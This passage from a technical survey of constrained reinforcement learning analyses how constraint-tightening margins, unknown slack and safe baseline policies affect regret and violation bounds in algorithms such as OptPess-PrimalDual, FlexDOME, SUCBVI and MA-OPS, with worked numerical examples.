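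These errors grow with the number of states and steps. If the estimated probability of each next state is off by at most β, and the total cost of the remaining steps is at most H, then the expected future cost is off by at most SHβ. An error of up to β in the action's own cost brings the total to (1 + SH)β per action. With 10 states and 5 steps, the bound is 51β, of which 50β comes from the transitions. A margin in a CMDP has to cover this model error as well as the growth of the dual variable.

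### A margin that covers model error

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, extend the idea behind the pessimistic-optimistic bandit algorithm to this setting. Their primal-dual learner, OptPess-PrimalDual, estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its past visits. It then raises each reward estimate and lowers each cost estimate by (1 + SH)β, where β is a confidence radius that shrinks like 1/√n after n visits. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the policy π_k with the highest reward after penalising costs with weight Q_k/V_k. As in the bandit algorithm, it adds a signed cost and a margin ε_k to the dual variable, and then runs the policy for one episode. The signed cost is the optimistic estimate for the whole policy, ĝ_k(π_k), so chance variation in a single episode does not directly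 affect the dual variable.

The designer supplies the slack δ but no strictly feasible policy. The reward weight and the margin are

$$V_k=\delta H\sqrt k,\qquad \varepsilon_k=5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{\log(k/p')+1}{\sqrt{k\log(k/p')}},\qquad p'=\frac{p}{16S^2AH},$$

where p is the failure probability. Since Q is never lower than the sum of everything added to it, after K episodes

$$\sum_{k=1}^K g(\pi_k)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^K\big(g(\pi_k)-\hat g_k(\pi_k)\big)+Q_{K+1}-\sum_{k=1}^K\varepsilon_k .$$

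The right-hand side has three terms, and the parts that grow fastest with K are:

| Term | Leading part of the bound |
|---|---|
| Underestimated costs | +8H²√(S³AK log(K/p′)) |
| Dual variable | +8H²√K |
| Sum of the margins | −10H²√(S³AK log(K/p′)) |

The margins cover the underestimated costs and leave a surplus of 2H²√(S³AK log(K/p′)). This surplus exceeds 8H²√K in all but the smallest problems because of the extra factor S³A log(K/p′) under the root. The drift argument bounds the dual variable, and the slack cancels out of this bound because V_k is proportional to δ. The expression for ε_k looks odd because it is roughly the amount by which 10H²√(S³Ak log(k/p′)) grows from one episode to the next.

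The violation therefore stays below a constant independent of K with probability at least 1 − p. Regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/δ, plus a term of order H⁵S³A/δ² that depends on K only through logarithms. The untightened learners of Efroni and colleagues have regret of order H²√(S³AK), so the margin multiplies the leading term by H/δ. This factor comes from the mixture argument, in which the reward gap can now be as large as H.

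### How large the constant is

The constant comes from the early episodes. Until the margin falls to half the slack, the proof allows the learner to exceed the allowance by the largest possible amount in every episode. It also allows the dual variable to grow by the sum of the margins up to that point.

Take 5 steps, 10 states, 5 actions, a slack of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The formula then gives the following margins:

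| Episode | Margin | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | |
| 1 million | 48 | |
| 107 million | 5 | highest possible cost of an episode |
| 2.9 billion | 1 | the slack |
| 12 billion | 0.5 | half the slack |

At one episode per second, 12 billion episodes take about 385 years. If the allowance is 2, a learner can exceed it by at most 3 per episode, and the leading terms of the constant come to about 48 billion. Exceeding the allowance by 3 in each of the first 12 billion episodes would produce a violation of only 36 billion, so the theorem gives a designer no useful limit for a run of that length or shorter. "Constant" means only that the bound does not grow with K. As K increases, the margins increasingly offset the other terms, and the same inequality brings the bound down to zero after roughly four trillion episodes, ignoring lower-order terms.

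Actual violation should be far smaller. The first margin raises the dual variable to about 5,000 in the second episode, while the shadow price in this example is at most H/δ = 5. From then on the learner tries almost exclusively to keep costs low, and it exceeds the allowance mainly while learning which actions have low costs. But even with accurate estimates it can stay only about 1 below the allowance per episode, so the dual variable takes around 11 billion episodes to fall back. Until then the learner largely ignores the reward. A designer who wanted a useful policy sooner would have to shrink the margin and give up the guarantee.

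### Safety in every episode from a known safe policy

Even with a reasonable constant, OptPess-PrimalDual would violate the constraint in some early episodes. The second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, OptPess-LP, avoids this if the designer supplies a strictly feasible policy π₀ and its expected cost. It adds (1 + SH)β to each cost estimate, whereas OptPess-PrimalDual subtracts it, and it uses no dual variable or common margin. It considers only policies whose total cost under these pessimistic estimates stays within the allowance. With probability at least 1 − p, all of these policies satisfy the constraint in every episode.

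In effect, each policy gets its own margin. The margin is large for a policy that often visits unfamiliar states and small for one that stays in states where the learner has plenty of data. A single margin for all policies would have to be large enough for the least familiar policy.

At first the estimates are so cautious that even π₀ appears to break the constraint. The learner plays π₀ anyway, until the pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the allowance. This takes at most on the order of H⁴S³A/δ² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the slack is 1 or less. After that, the learner solves a linear program before each episode to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that appear safe under its cautious estimates. The guarantee covers the expected cost of each episode's policy, so the cost of a single episode can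 still exceed the allowance by chance.

Restricting the learner to pessimistically safe policies can hinder exploration. An optimistic learner normally has the best policy among its candidates and overestimates that policy's reward, so the policy it chooses must have an estimated reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward. In OptPess-LP, uncertainty about costs can exclude the best policy. If the learner then settled on a familiar policy with a lower reward, it might never visit the states it needs to learn about. OptPess-LP therefore adds a larger bonus to the reward of unfamiliar actions.

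The size of this bonus follows from another mixture. Suppose the pessimistic cost of the best policy exceeds the allowance by u. The pessimistic cost of π₀ is at least δ/2 below the allowance, so a coin that picks π₀ with probability

$$\frac{u}{u+\delta/2}$$

gives a mix that the learner considers safe. The mix earns up to H less whenever the coin picks π₀. An extra bonus on the best policy can make up for this loss, but it counts only when the coin picks that policy, so it has to be at least 2Hu/δ. The excess u can be twice the pessimistic cost bonus, because the data may already overestimate the cost by as much as the learner then adds. The reward bonus is therefore β multiplied by

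$$1+SH+\frac{4H(1+SH)}{\delta}.$$

In the example with 10 states and 5 steps, this factor is 1,071 for a slack of 1 and 10,251 for a slack of 0.1. A learner that only had to allow for errors in its model would use a factor of 51. When slack is small, even a small excess in pessimistic cost means the mix must put heavy weight on π₀, so the bonus must offset a larger loss.

The larger bonus also makes the learner overestimate its chosen policies' rewards by more, which gives regret of order H³√(S³AK)/δ, the same leading order as for OptPess-PrimalDual. OptPess-PrimalDual has the advantage of needing no safe policy and no linear program. In an appendix, Liu, Zhou and colleagues relax the assumption that the designer knows the exact cost of π₀.

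### Model-free learning, long-run averages and policy gradients

Both algorithms store an estimate of every transition probability, which takes a lot of memory when there are many states. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) avoids this with Triple-Q, which stores only two estimates for each state, action and step: the total reward and the total cost still to come. These totals depend on the policy, which changes with the Lagrange multiplier. A learner with a model can recalculate them at once, but Triple-Q has to relearn them from experience, so it holds the multiplier fixed for K^0.6 episodes at a time.

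The slower updates require a larger margin, of order K^(−0.2), and lead to regret of order K^0.8/δ. Violation is zero, both in expectation and with high probability, once K is large enough for the margin to be at most half the slack. The designer does not need to know δ, but the number of episodes needed depends on it. With the same states, actions, steps and slack as before, the formula gives about 10⁵².

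Because the algorithm does not use δ, its reward weight no longer cancels the 1/δ in the growth of the dual variable, so the margin needs an additional logarithmic factor to outgrow it. This also requires K to be at least e^(1/δ).

Some systems, such as a sensor that must limit its average power use, run without episodes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) presents an algorithm for this case, C-UCRL. It computes a new policy only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. A policy that starts at step t must have an average signed cost of at most −c√(log t/t) under some transition model that is plausible given the data. The algorithm has no dual variable, so the margin covers model error, random fluctuations and the time each new policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

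Over T steps, C-UCRL has regret of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors, and zero violation with probability at least 1 − T^(−5/4). Aggarwal and colleagues assume that the learner knows every reward and cost and that the process is ergodic, meaning the influence of the starting state fades under any policy. The coefficient c must be larger if this influence fades slowly. For a wider class of processes, the method they describe has regret and violation of order T^(2/3).

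Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, to improve the penalised reward. Ying and colleagues use such a method with a fixed margin of order T^(−1/3), which brings the average violation over T updates to zero. If the objective is strongly concave in the visit frequencies, a margin of order T^(−1/2) is enough, and the average shortfall in reward also shrinks at that faster rate. Their proof assumes exact gradients, so the margin covers only optimisation error, and they leave the effect of sampling to future work. They ran their navigation experiment without a margin.

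### When policies oscillate

Except for the OptPess-LP result, these guarantees cover totals or averages, which can meet the constraint even when many episodes are unsafe. In the noiseless run on arms A and B, a margin of 0.01 removed the total violation. But if each round counts as a one-step episode, the strong violation is still about 1,200, compared with 1,260 without the margin.

The learner achieves the right mix only on average over time, by switching between the two arms as the dual variable crosses 1. With a margin, it plays A in slightly fewer episodes, but those episodes are no safer. OptPess-PrimalDual has the same weakness because its backward induction picks a single action for each state and step. If the best policy has to randomise, the learner can only approximate it by switching policies between episodes. To reduce strong violation, it has to randomise within each episode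 and keep the action probabilities steady across episodes.

Zuo and colleagues achieve this with regularisation, which changes the learner's objective in two ways. First, it adds a small reward for the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The learner's best policy then changes smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier. In the two-arm problem with a regularisation weight of 0.1, it plays A half the time when the multiplier is 1 and 40% of the time when the multiplier is 1.08.

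Second, a quadratic penalty pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero, which damps its swings but also makes it too low. Without a margin, the multiplier in this example would settle at about 0.93, where the learner plays A in 59% of rounds and exceeds the allowance by 0.093 on average. A margin of 0.108 brings the learner back to playing A in 40% of rounds.

### Covering the error of each episode

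The algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, FlexDOME, lowers the regularisation weight w_t and the margin ε_t together as it learns. Let Φ_t measure the distance between the current policy and price and the solution of the regularised, tightened problem. Once the margin is at most half the slack, the excess expected cost in episode t is at most

$$\Big(H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t}+\frac{4H}{\delta}\,w_t-\varepsilon_t\Big)^{+}.$$

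The first term is the error from not having reached that solution yet, and the second is the bias from regularisation. In OptPess-PrimalDual, a surplus of margin in one episode can offset a shortage in another. This bound takes the positive part in each episode, so ε_t has to cover both errors in every episode.

The margin can shrink only as fast as the slowest-decaying error. With FlexDOME's step size of t^(−5/6) and regularisation weight of t^(−1/6), estimation errors contribute a term of order t^(−1/3) to Φ_t, apart from logarithms. The excess cost depends on the square root of Φ_t, so it shrinks only like t^(−1/6). The margin must shrink at the same rate, with a large enough coefficient and a logarithmic factor.

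With high probability, the strong violation then grows no faster than a power of log T over T episodes, so Zuo and colleagues call it near-constant. The margins add up to order T^(5/6), as does the strong regret, which counts only episodes that earn less than the best policy. For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, whereas √T is 1,000. In exchange for this higher regret, FlexDOME gives a guarantee for the current policy. If the step size, regularisation and margin are chosen for a target accuracy x, the policy after order x⁻⁴ log(1/x) episodes satisfies the constraint exactly and earns within order x of the best reward.

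The learner does not need to be given a strictly feasible policy, but it must know the slack, or a lower bound on it, because the learner caps the Lagrange multiplier at 4H/δ. If the allowance varies at random, the learner can estimate its mean from samples.

The guarantee again allows the largest possible violation until the margin falls to half the slack. Because the margin shrinks like t^(−1/6), halving the slack makes this phase about 64 times as long. With 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, a slack of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the phase lasts more than 10¹³ episodes, even if another constant that depends on the problem's size is only 1.

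The experiments use CMDPs of this size, generated at random so that reward and constraint conflict. Zuo and colleagues multiply the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value is too cautious. Over five runs, FlexDOME kept the violation in each episode close to zero, while an ordinary primal-dual learner and a regularised one without a margin, UOpt-RPGPD, oscillated and accumulated strong violation. With a fixed allowance, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the regularisation from FlexDOME brought back severe oscillations. The results support combining regularisation with a small margin, but they do not test the margin in the theorem.

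Near-constant strong violation may not require regret of order T^(5/6). Zuo and colleagues credit 2025 work by Stradi and others with near-constant strong violation and regret of order √T, although good episodes can offset bad ones in that regret, and the guarantee for rewards does not cover the final policy. Several other algorithms in the comparison by Zuo and colleagues have strong regret and strong violation both of order √T. OptPess-LP avoids strong violation with regret of order √K, but only when the designer can supply a safe policy.

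### A limit when every step counts

A policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode can still pass through an unsafe state, as long as the expected total cost stays within the allowance. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, apply the constraint at every step instead. Each state has an unknown cost and is unsafe if that cost exceeds a threshold. Every visit to an unsafe state adds the excess to the violation, and visits to safe states don't offset it, even within the same episode.

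They prove a lower bound for this measure. Let T = HK be the total number of steps. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 in every problem, then in some problem its expected violation is at least of order √(ST). The violation therefore remains even if regret is allowed to grow in proportion to the number of episodes, as long as the constant is small enough.

A rough calculation suggests why. With 10 states and a million steps, the learner visits each state 100,000 times on average, so its estimate of a state's cost is typically off by about 0.003. It cannot reliably tell a state that is 0.003 above the threshold from one that is 0.003 below it. If it avoids all such states and they are safe, it may lose a large part of the reward. If it uses them and they are unsafe, the violation is 0.003 times a million, or about 3,000, which is close to √(ST).

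The positive results for total cost and for each episode's expected cost depend on Slater's condition, which Xiong and colleagues do not assume. They assume only that some policy never enters an unsafe state. That policy may visit states exactly at the threshold, which leaves no slack for a margin. The learner also does not know any safe action in advance.

How the constraint counts costs also matters. A learner with slack in its expected cost can visit a doubtful state slightly less often and a lower-cost state slightly more often. This brings the episode's expected cost below the limit, even if the doubtful state's cost is slightly too high. Under the step-wise measure, these changes make unsafe visits rarer, but each remaining one still adds its full excess to the violation. In the example above, a safe alternative with a cost well below the threshold would therefore not remove the difficulty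 if its reward were much lower.

Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, SUCBVI, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on T. It starts by treating every state as safe and marks a state as unsafe once the data show that its cost exceeds the threshold. It avoids unsafe states and works backwards from them to find and avoid states where every action risks leading to danger. An episode may still incur violations when an action leads to a next state the learner has not seen it lead to before. This can happen at most S²AH times, which adds a violation of order S²AH².

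If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the part of the violation that grows with T disappears. The learner needs about 1/gap² visits to recognise an unsafe state, and when the excess is close to the gap, those visits add a violation of about 1/gap. Over S states, the total is of order S/gap, not counting logarithms and the S²AH² term. With 10 states and a gap of 0.1, that is about 100.

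Xiong and colleagues also ran OptPess and Triple-Q on their step-wise problem. Both converged to the best reward achievable under a limit on expected violation, while SUCBVI converged to the best reward achievable without ever entering an unsafe state.

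## Learning when the slack is unknown

The slack depends on average costs that the learner has yet to estimate, but many of the algorithms above need a value for it before the first round. They use it in four places:

| Use of δ | Example | If the guess is too low | If the guess is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weight V | δ√(2t/3) in the pessimistic-optimistic algorithm | Regret rises | Q can outgrow the margins |
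| Cap on the price | 8B/δ in Zhou and Ji's algorithm with a margin, 4H/δ in FlexDOME | Regret rises | The cap can fall below the shadow price |
| Size of the margin | The reserve of 16R/δ in the method of Slivkins and colleagues | The reserve costs more reward | The reserve may not cover the overshoot |
| Reward bonus | The factor 4H(1 + SH)/δ in OptPess-LP | Regret rises | The learner may neglect the best policy |

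A value above the true slack can invalidate the guarantee, but any value below it is valid, because a policy that stays 0.2 below the allowance also stays 0.1 below it.

### What a wrong guess does

Let δ′ be the value that the designer gives the pessimistic-optimistic algorithm, and δ the true slack. With one constraint, δ′ affects only the reward weight, V_t = δ′√(2t/3), since the margin √(6/t) does not depend on the slack. The drift argument still works with the true slack, and it limits Q to about 4V_τ/δ, or 3.27(δ′/δ)√τ. The margins still add up to about 4.90√τ. After τ rounds, the expected total signed cost is therefore at most

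$$\text{a constant that depends on }\delta\;+\;\Big(3.27\,\frac{\delta'}{\delta}-4.90\Big)\sqrt\tau .$$

The bracket is negative only if δ′ is less than 1.5 times δ. The waiting time until the bound reaches zero depends on how far below zero the bracket is:

| δ′/δ | Value of the bracket | Waiting time, relative to a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.27 | one quarter |
| 1 | −1.63 | 1 |
| 1.25 | −0.82 | 4 times |
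| 1.4 | −0.33 | 25 times |
| 1.5 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 2 | +1.63 | no guarantee |

Above 1.5, the bound grows like √τ, so the proof no longer excludes the kind of violation that the margin was meant to remove.

A low guess δ′ of the true slack δ shortens the wait but raises the regret bound. The tightening term, 4.90√τ/δ, doesn't change because it depends on the true slack. The loss from maximising a penalised score is about 2.45√τ/δ′, so it grows in proportion to 1/δ′, as does the term for the early rounds in which the margin exceeds the slack. With a slack of 0.2 and a million rounds, the tightening term is about 24,500. The loss from the penalised score is about 12,200 if the guess is correct and 122,000 if the guess is 0.02.

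A designer who knows only that the slack is between 0.1 and 0.2 could guess 0.1, or guess 0.2 and double the margin. If the slack is 0.1, the two √τ terms add up to about 73√τ with the low guess and 110√τ with the doubled margin. If it is 0.2, they add up to 49√τ and 61√τ respectively. The low guess gives the smaller total in both cases. In their four-armed test, Liu and colleagues in effect chose a high guess and a large margin. They set V_t to √t, which corresponds to a guess of 1.22, although the slack is 0.5. Their margins of 6/√t add up to 12√τ, which is more than the 8√τ bound on Q from the drift argument.

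A particular problem may tolerate much larger errors than the proof does. Take arm D, with reward 1 and signed cost +0.05, and arm E, with reward 0 and signed cost −0.05. The best mix plays each arm half the time. The slack is 0.05 and the shadow price is 10, because one unit of signed cost is worth ten units of reward. Without noise, and with the rewards known, 10,000 rounds of the pessimistic-optimistic algorithm give approximately:

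| Guess | Total signed cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −478 | 4,780 |
| 0.05 (correct) | −445 | 4,450 |
| 0.5 | −78 | 780 |
| 1 | +330 | −3,300 |

With the correct guess, the learner meets the constraint but plays D only about 550 times. The margin exceeds the slack for the first 2,400 rounds, and Q doesn't come back down until about round 7,900. A guess ten times too high gives a much better result. Violation persists only when the guess exceeds 0.6, twelve times the slack. The proof is stricter because it allows for Q settling at 80V_t, whereas in this example Q settles at 10V_t. The lowest guess does little harm here because the loss that grows like 1/δ′ comes mainly from fluctuations in the price, which are small without noise.

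Guessing the slack too high can do more damage when the guess sets a cap on the price. With rewards between −1 and 1, a guess of 0.9 puts Zhou and Ji's cap at 8.9, below the shadow price of 10 for arms D and E. At the cap, D scores 0.56 and E scores 0.44, so the learner ends up always playing D and overspends by 0.05 each round. The violation grows in proportion to T, and a larger margin does not help because the price cannot rise above the cap. The proof covers guesses below twice the true slack, since the cap for a correct guess is twice the largest possible shadow price.

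### Measuring the slack first

If the designer knows of a safe action, Liu and colleagues suggest playing it for a while to estimate its slack. Signed costs lie between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average of n plays overstates the true mean by more than √(2 ln(1/p)/n) with probability at most p, and the same holds for understating it. About 3,700 plays reduce this error bound to 0.05 at p = 1%. If the true slack is 0.2, subtracting 0.05 from the estimate gives a guess between 0.1 and 0.2. With arm B from the earlier examples, this phase loses about 740 in reward, however long the run is. For a slack of 0.02, the same relative accuracy takes 100 times as many plays.

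This method measures the slack of one action, which may be much smaller than the largest slack any policy attains. It also needs a safe action to start from. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) presents CV-OPS, an algorithm for a multi-step setting that doesn't need one. CV-OPS begins with a game between two learners. The first chooses policies that lower a weighted sum of the signed costs, and the second shifts the weights towards the constraint with the highest total signed cost.

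Let ρ be the largest slack of any policy. A policy with this slack stays at least ρ below every allowance, so it keeps every weighted sum at −ρ or lower. If both learners have low regret, the policies they play must therefore stay below the allowance by nearly ρ per episode on average, even on the worst constraint. The game ends when the total gap below the allowance on that constraint is at least twice the two learners' regret bounds plus a margin for noise. CV-OPS then subtracts a margin for noise from the average gap to get an estimate of ρ that lies between ρ/2 and ρ with high probability. From then on, it uses a random choice among the policies played in the game as its known safe policy.

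Each episode of the game can violate the constraint by up to H, the episode length. The game lasts at most on the order of 1/ρ⁴ episodes, so the strong violation is bounded by a constant. FlexDOME's guarantee is also constant, apart from logarithms. The constant here is large: for one-step episodes, a slack of 0.2 and a failure parameter of 1%, the limit is about 3 billion episodes even if the regret constants of both learners are zero. Stradi and colleagues note that order 1/ρ² episodes would be enough with a policy learner whose regret has no logarithmic factor, which would lower the limit in this example to about 55,000.

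Both methods assume that early costs are representative of later ones. If costs can change over time, an estimate from the first rounds may be wrong for the rest of the run.

### Using the length of the run instead

UC-CURL, the algorithm in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021), tightens the constraint by K√(log t/t). Like C-UCRL, it handles long-run averages without a dual variable, so it needs no value of δ to set a reward weight or a cap. The slack only has to be large enough for the tightened problem to have a solution.

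This condition is hard to meet at the start, when the margin is largest. In the simplest case of one cost and a constraint on its average, Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slack exceeds ST_M√A, where T_M is the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any policy. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, the slack cannot exceed 1, so the assumption fails in every problem with more than one state.

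The assumption becomes usable when the designer knows a lower limit T_l on the length of the run. UC-CURL then starts with the margin it would otherwise reach at step T_l and keeps it fixed until that step. This multiplies the required slack by √(log T_l/T_l). With 10 states, 5 actions and T_M = 10, the required slack falls from 224 to 0.1 if the designer knows the run will last at least 92 million steps. The designer does not have to give the algorithm a value for the slack, but still has to judge whether the run is long enough for it.

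The coefficient K must be of order ST_M√A, so the designer also needs a rough estimate of T_M. Agarwal and colleagues call this parameter a major limitation. In their simulations of a queue, with 100 runs of 100,000 steps, larger values of K reduced both the violation and the reward. Their "zero" violation allows a constant total excess, which becomes negligible per step as the run gets longer.

Over very long runs, a learner doesn't need to know the slack if its margin has an extra logarithmic factor, as in Triple-Q. Suppose the pessimistic-optimistic learner uses V_t = √t and a margin of (log t)/√t. For slack δ, the drift argument limits Q to about 4√t/δ. The margins add up to about (2 log t − 4)√t, which exceeds that limit once log t exceeds 2 + 2/δ. Reaching that point takes about 160,000 rounds for a slack of 0.2 and 3.6 billion for a slack of 0.1, even ignoring the constant terms in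 the bound.

### Prices without a known cap

*No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) removes the cap on the price. As in the method of Slivkins and colleagues, one algorithm chooses the actions and another sets the prices, here by gradient descent. The method also works when rewards and costs change arbitrarily, a setting where ordinary no-regret algorithms can fail.

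Their counterexample has three actions. The first always earns nothing and saves ρ. The other two each earn 1 per round at zero signed cost, one in the first third of the run and the other in the second third. In the last third, both earn nothing and have a signed cost of 1. A learner that picks the right action in each of the first two phases earns 2T/3, compared with T/3 for either action alone. The extra T/3 can offset later losses, so the learner can keep choosing one of these two actions in the last third, violate the constraint by an amount proportional to T, and still have no regret over the whole run.

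Bernasconi and colleagues therefore require low regret on every interval of rounds. If the price stays high during an interval, a strictly feasible strategy has a high penalised score throughout. The action learner must come close to that score within the interval. It can do so only by underspending, which lowers the price. The price thus stays bounded without a cap, provided the action learner's regret does not grow too quickly with the size of the payoffs.

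When rewards and costs come from fixed distributions, both regret and violation are of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. When they change arbitrarily, the learner earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of what the best unconstrained action would earn, minus a term that grows more slowly than T. No algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than T can guarantee a larger fraction.

These guarantees do not bring the violation to zero. The total signed cost is at most the final price divided by the step size of the gradient descent. With one constraint and a regret bound of exactly √T for the action learner, the prescribed step size is at most 1/(800√T). Even if the final price is only 1, as for arms A and B, the violation bound is at least 800√T, which is larger than T when T is below 640,000. A margin that cancels this bound would have to allow for the highest price the learner might reach, which again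 depends on the slack.

A simpler approach sets a cap that depends only on T. In Zhou and Ji's inequality, a cap of C gives regret of order C√T. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot be below −T, so the violation is at most of order √T + T/C, even with no slack. Setting C = T^(1/4) makes both the regret and violation bounds grow like T^(3/4). In 2022, Castiglioni and colleagues proved a guarantee with this growth rate for arbitrarily small slack.

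For a fixed positive slack δ, this cap eventually exceeds twice the shadow price. The violation bound then improves to order √T, with a coefficient that does not depend on δ, and a margin of order 1/√T can remove the violation if it is at most half the slack. The cap is high enough once T reaches 256/δ⁴, which is 160,000 rounds for a slack of 0.2. Not knowing δ raises the regret from order √T to order T^(3/4).

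### From a small known slack to a larger one

CV-OPS may violate the constraint while it searches for a safe policy. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows how to avoid this when the designer can supply a safe policy, even one with very little slack.

They study the episodic setting of the previous section, with costs drawn independently in each episode from one unknown distribution. Losses between 0 and 1 replace rewards and can change arbitrarily from episode to episode. The learner sees losses and costs only for the actions it takes, and it knows the number of episodes T. The benchmark for regret is the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraints.

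The designer supplies the safe policy and an upper bound on its expected cost for each constraint. Each bound must be strictly below that constraint's allowance, and d is the smallest gap. Most earlier work on this problem assumed these costs were known exactly. With upper bounds, a small d can mean either that the policy has little slack or that the designer knows little about it. The largest slack, ρ, is unknown.

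Zuo and Stradi build on S-OPS, another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues. Before each episode, S-OPS picks a candidate policy with low estimated loss and calculates the highest cost that is plausible given the data. If this exceeds the allowance by u, the learner plays the safe policy with probability

$$\frac{u}{u+d}$$

and the candidate otherwise. With several constraints, it uses the largest of these probabilities. The expected cost of the mix is then within every allowance. For u = 1 and d = 0.02, the learner plays the safe policy in 98% of episodes.

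Stradi and colleagues proved regret of order √T/d² for S-OPS when d is below 1. Zuo and Stradi improve this to √T/d. The probability of playing the safe policy equals u/d times the probability of playing the candidate. The data that reduce u come mostly from episodes in which the learner plays the candidate, so the sum of u, weighted by the candidate's probability, grows only like √T. Dividing this sum by d bounds the expected number of episodes spent on the safe policy. The older proof summed u without these weights, which added another factor of 1/d to the bound.

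Regret of √T/d is still high if d is 0.02 and some other policy has a slack of 0.2. MA-OPS, the new algorithm, therefore looks for a policy with more slack before it tries to reduce the loss:

1. It finds the policy with the largest slack under the most favourable costs and transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. With high probability, this optimistic slack is at least ρ.
2. If d is at least half the optimistic slack, the search ends and the learner keeps the original safe policy.
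3. Otherwise, it calculates the new policy's slack under the least favourable plausible costs and transitions. If this pessimistic slack is at least half the optimistic slack, the search ends and the new policy replaces the old one.
4. If neither test succeeds, the learner mixes the new policy with the original one by the S-OPS rule until it has played the new policy once. It then updates its estimates and starts again.

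When the search ends, the chosen policy has a known slack of at least ρ/2. S-OPS then uses it as the safe policy for the remaining episodes.

With high probability, every mix in the search satisfies the constraints throughout the run. As with OptPess-LP, the guarantee covers expected cost, and here the expectation includes the coin toss. When the coin selects the new policy for an episode, that policy may violate the constraint on its own, so the guarantee would not suit a system in which each executed policy has to be safe.

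The search is short because the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic slack limits both the number of exploratory episodes and the number of episodes run with the original policy before each one. The gap is more than ρ/2 whenever the search continues. Over n exploratory episodes, the gaps add up to order √n at most, so there are at most about 1/ρ² such episodes, and their gaps add up to about 1/ρ. The expected number of episodes with the original policy before each exploratory episode is at most the gap divided by d. The whole search therefore takes about 1/(dρ) episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on problem size. For d = 0.02 and ρ = 0.2, this is 250. Assuming the lowest possible exploration probability throughout would give a looser bound of about 1/(dρ²), or 1,250.

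The full bound on the search grows quickly with the size of the problem. It is of order H²X²A/(dρ), where X counts each state separately at each step. With 10 states, 5 steps and 5 actions, X is about 50. For ρ = 1 and d = 0.1, the expression comes to about 3 million episodes, without its constant and logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments, so it is unclear how much shorter the search would be in practice.

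With high probability, MA-OPS satisfies the constraints in every episode and has regret of order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho},$$

again leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. The slack of the supplied policy affects only the second term, which does not grow with T.

### Why both terms are necessary

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with this safety guarantee can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. The result requires d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8 and T ≥ 1/(dρ). It covers only one-step problems with one constraint and three actions, so it does not show how regret depends on the number of states or steps. For each term, they construct two problems that the learner cannot easily tell apart. The losses are constant in all these problems, so the difficulty comes only from the unknown costs.

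The pair for √T/ρ is:

| | Loss | Signed cost, first problem | Signed cost, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe action | 1/2 | −d | −d |
| Second action | 0 | 1/(8√T) | 0 |
| Third action | 1/2 | −ρ | −ρ |

In the second problem, the best policy always plays the second action. In the first, always playing that action would slightly violate the constraint, so a safe learner must play the other actions with probability about 1/(8ρ√T) in every episode. Even T observations are too few to distinguish the two problems reliably. The learner must therefore take the same precaution in the second problem, where each use of the other actions adds 1/2 to the loss. The total loss over T episodes is at least √T/(32ρ).

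The pair for 1/(dρ) applies when d is at most ρ/4:

| | Loss | Signed cost, first problem | Signed cost, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe action | 1 | −d | −d |
| Second action | 0 | −ρ | +2ρ |
| Third action | 0 | +2ρ | −ρ |

One of the two new actions would solve the learner's problem, but the learner does not know which. A policy that is safe in both problems can play them with a total probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d), or one sixth for d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. The learner needs about 1/ρ² observations to tell the actions apart. It can collect them in only about a fraction d/ρ of episodes, so it needs about 1/(dρ) episodes. Until then, it plays the safe action at least two thirds of the time and loses 1 each time.

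The constants in the proof are small. For d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the second bound guarantees a regret of only about 0.9, so the result shows how regret grows but gives little information about its size in a particular problem.

The √T/ρ argument uses the total probability of the other actions over the run, so it also applies to a learner that only has to keep its summed expected costs within the budget at round T with high probability. The factor of 1/δ in the regret of the tightened algorithms is therefore unavoidable in the worst case for learners that see costs only after acting. The 1/(dρ) argument does not extend to a total budget, because the learner could try both new actions freely at the start and make up for the excess later with the one that saves ρ per round.

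## When the slack is small or absent

Most of the guarantees so far get worse as the slack δ shrinks, but they do not all fail at the same point. The pessimistic-optimistic algorithm of Liu and colleagues has three separate limits, given here for one constraint:

- Its margin shrinks like 1/√t. Until about round 1/δ², the margin is larger than the slack, so no policy can satisfy the tightened constraint.
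- Its guarantee of zero violation starts only after about 1/δ⁴ rounds.
- Its regret bound grows like √T/δ. When δ is near 1/√T the bound is near T, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no learner can lose more than T anyway.

For a run of a million rounds, leaving out all constants and logarithms, these expressions give:

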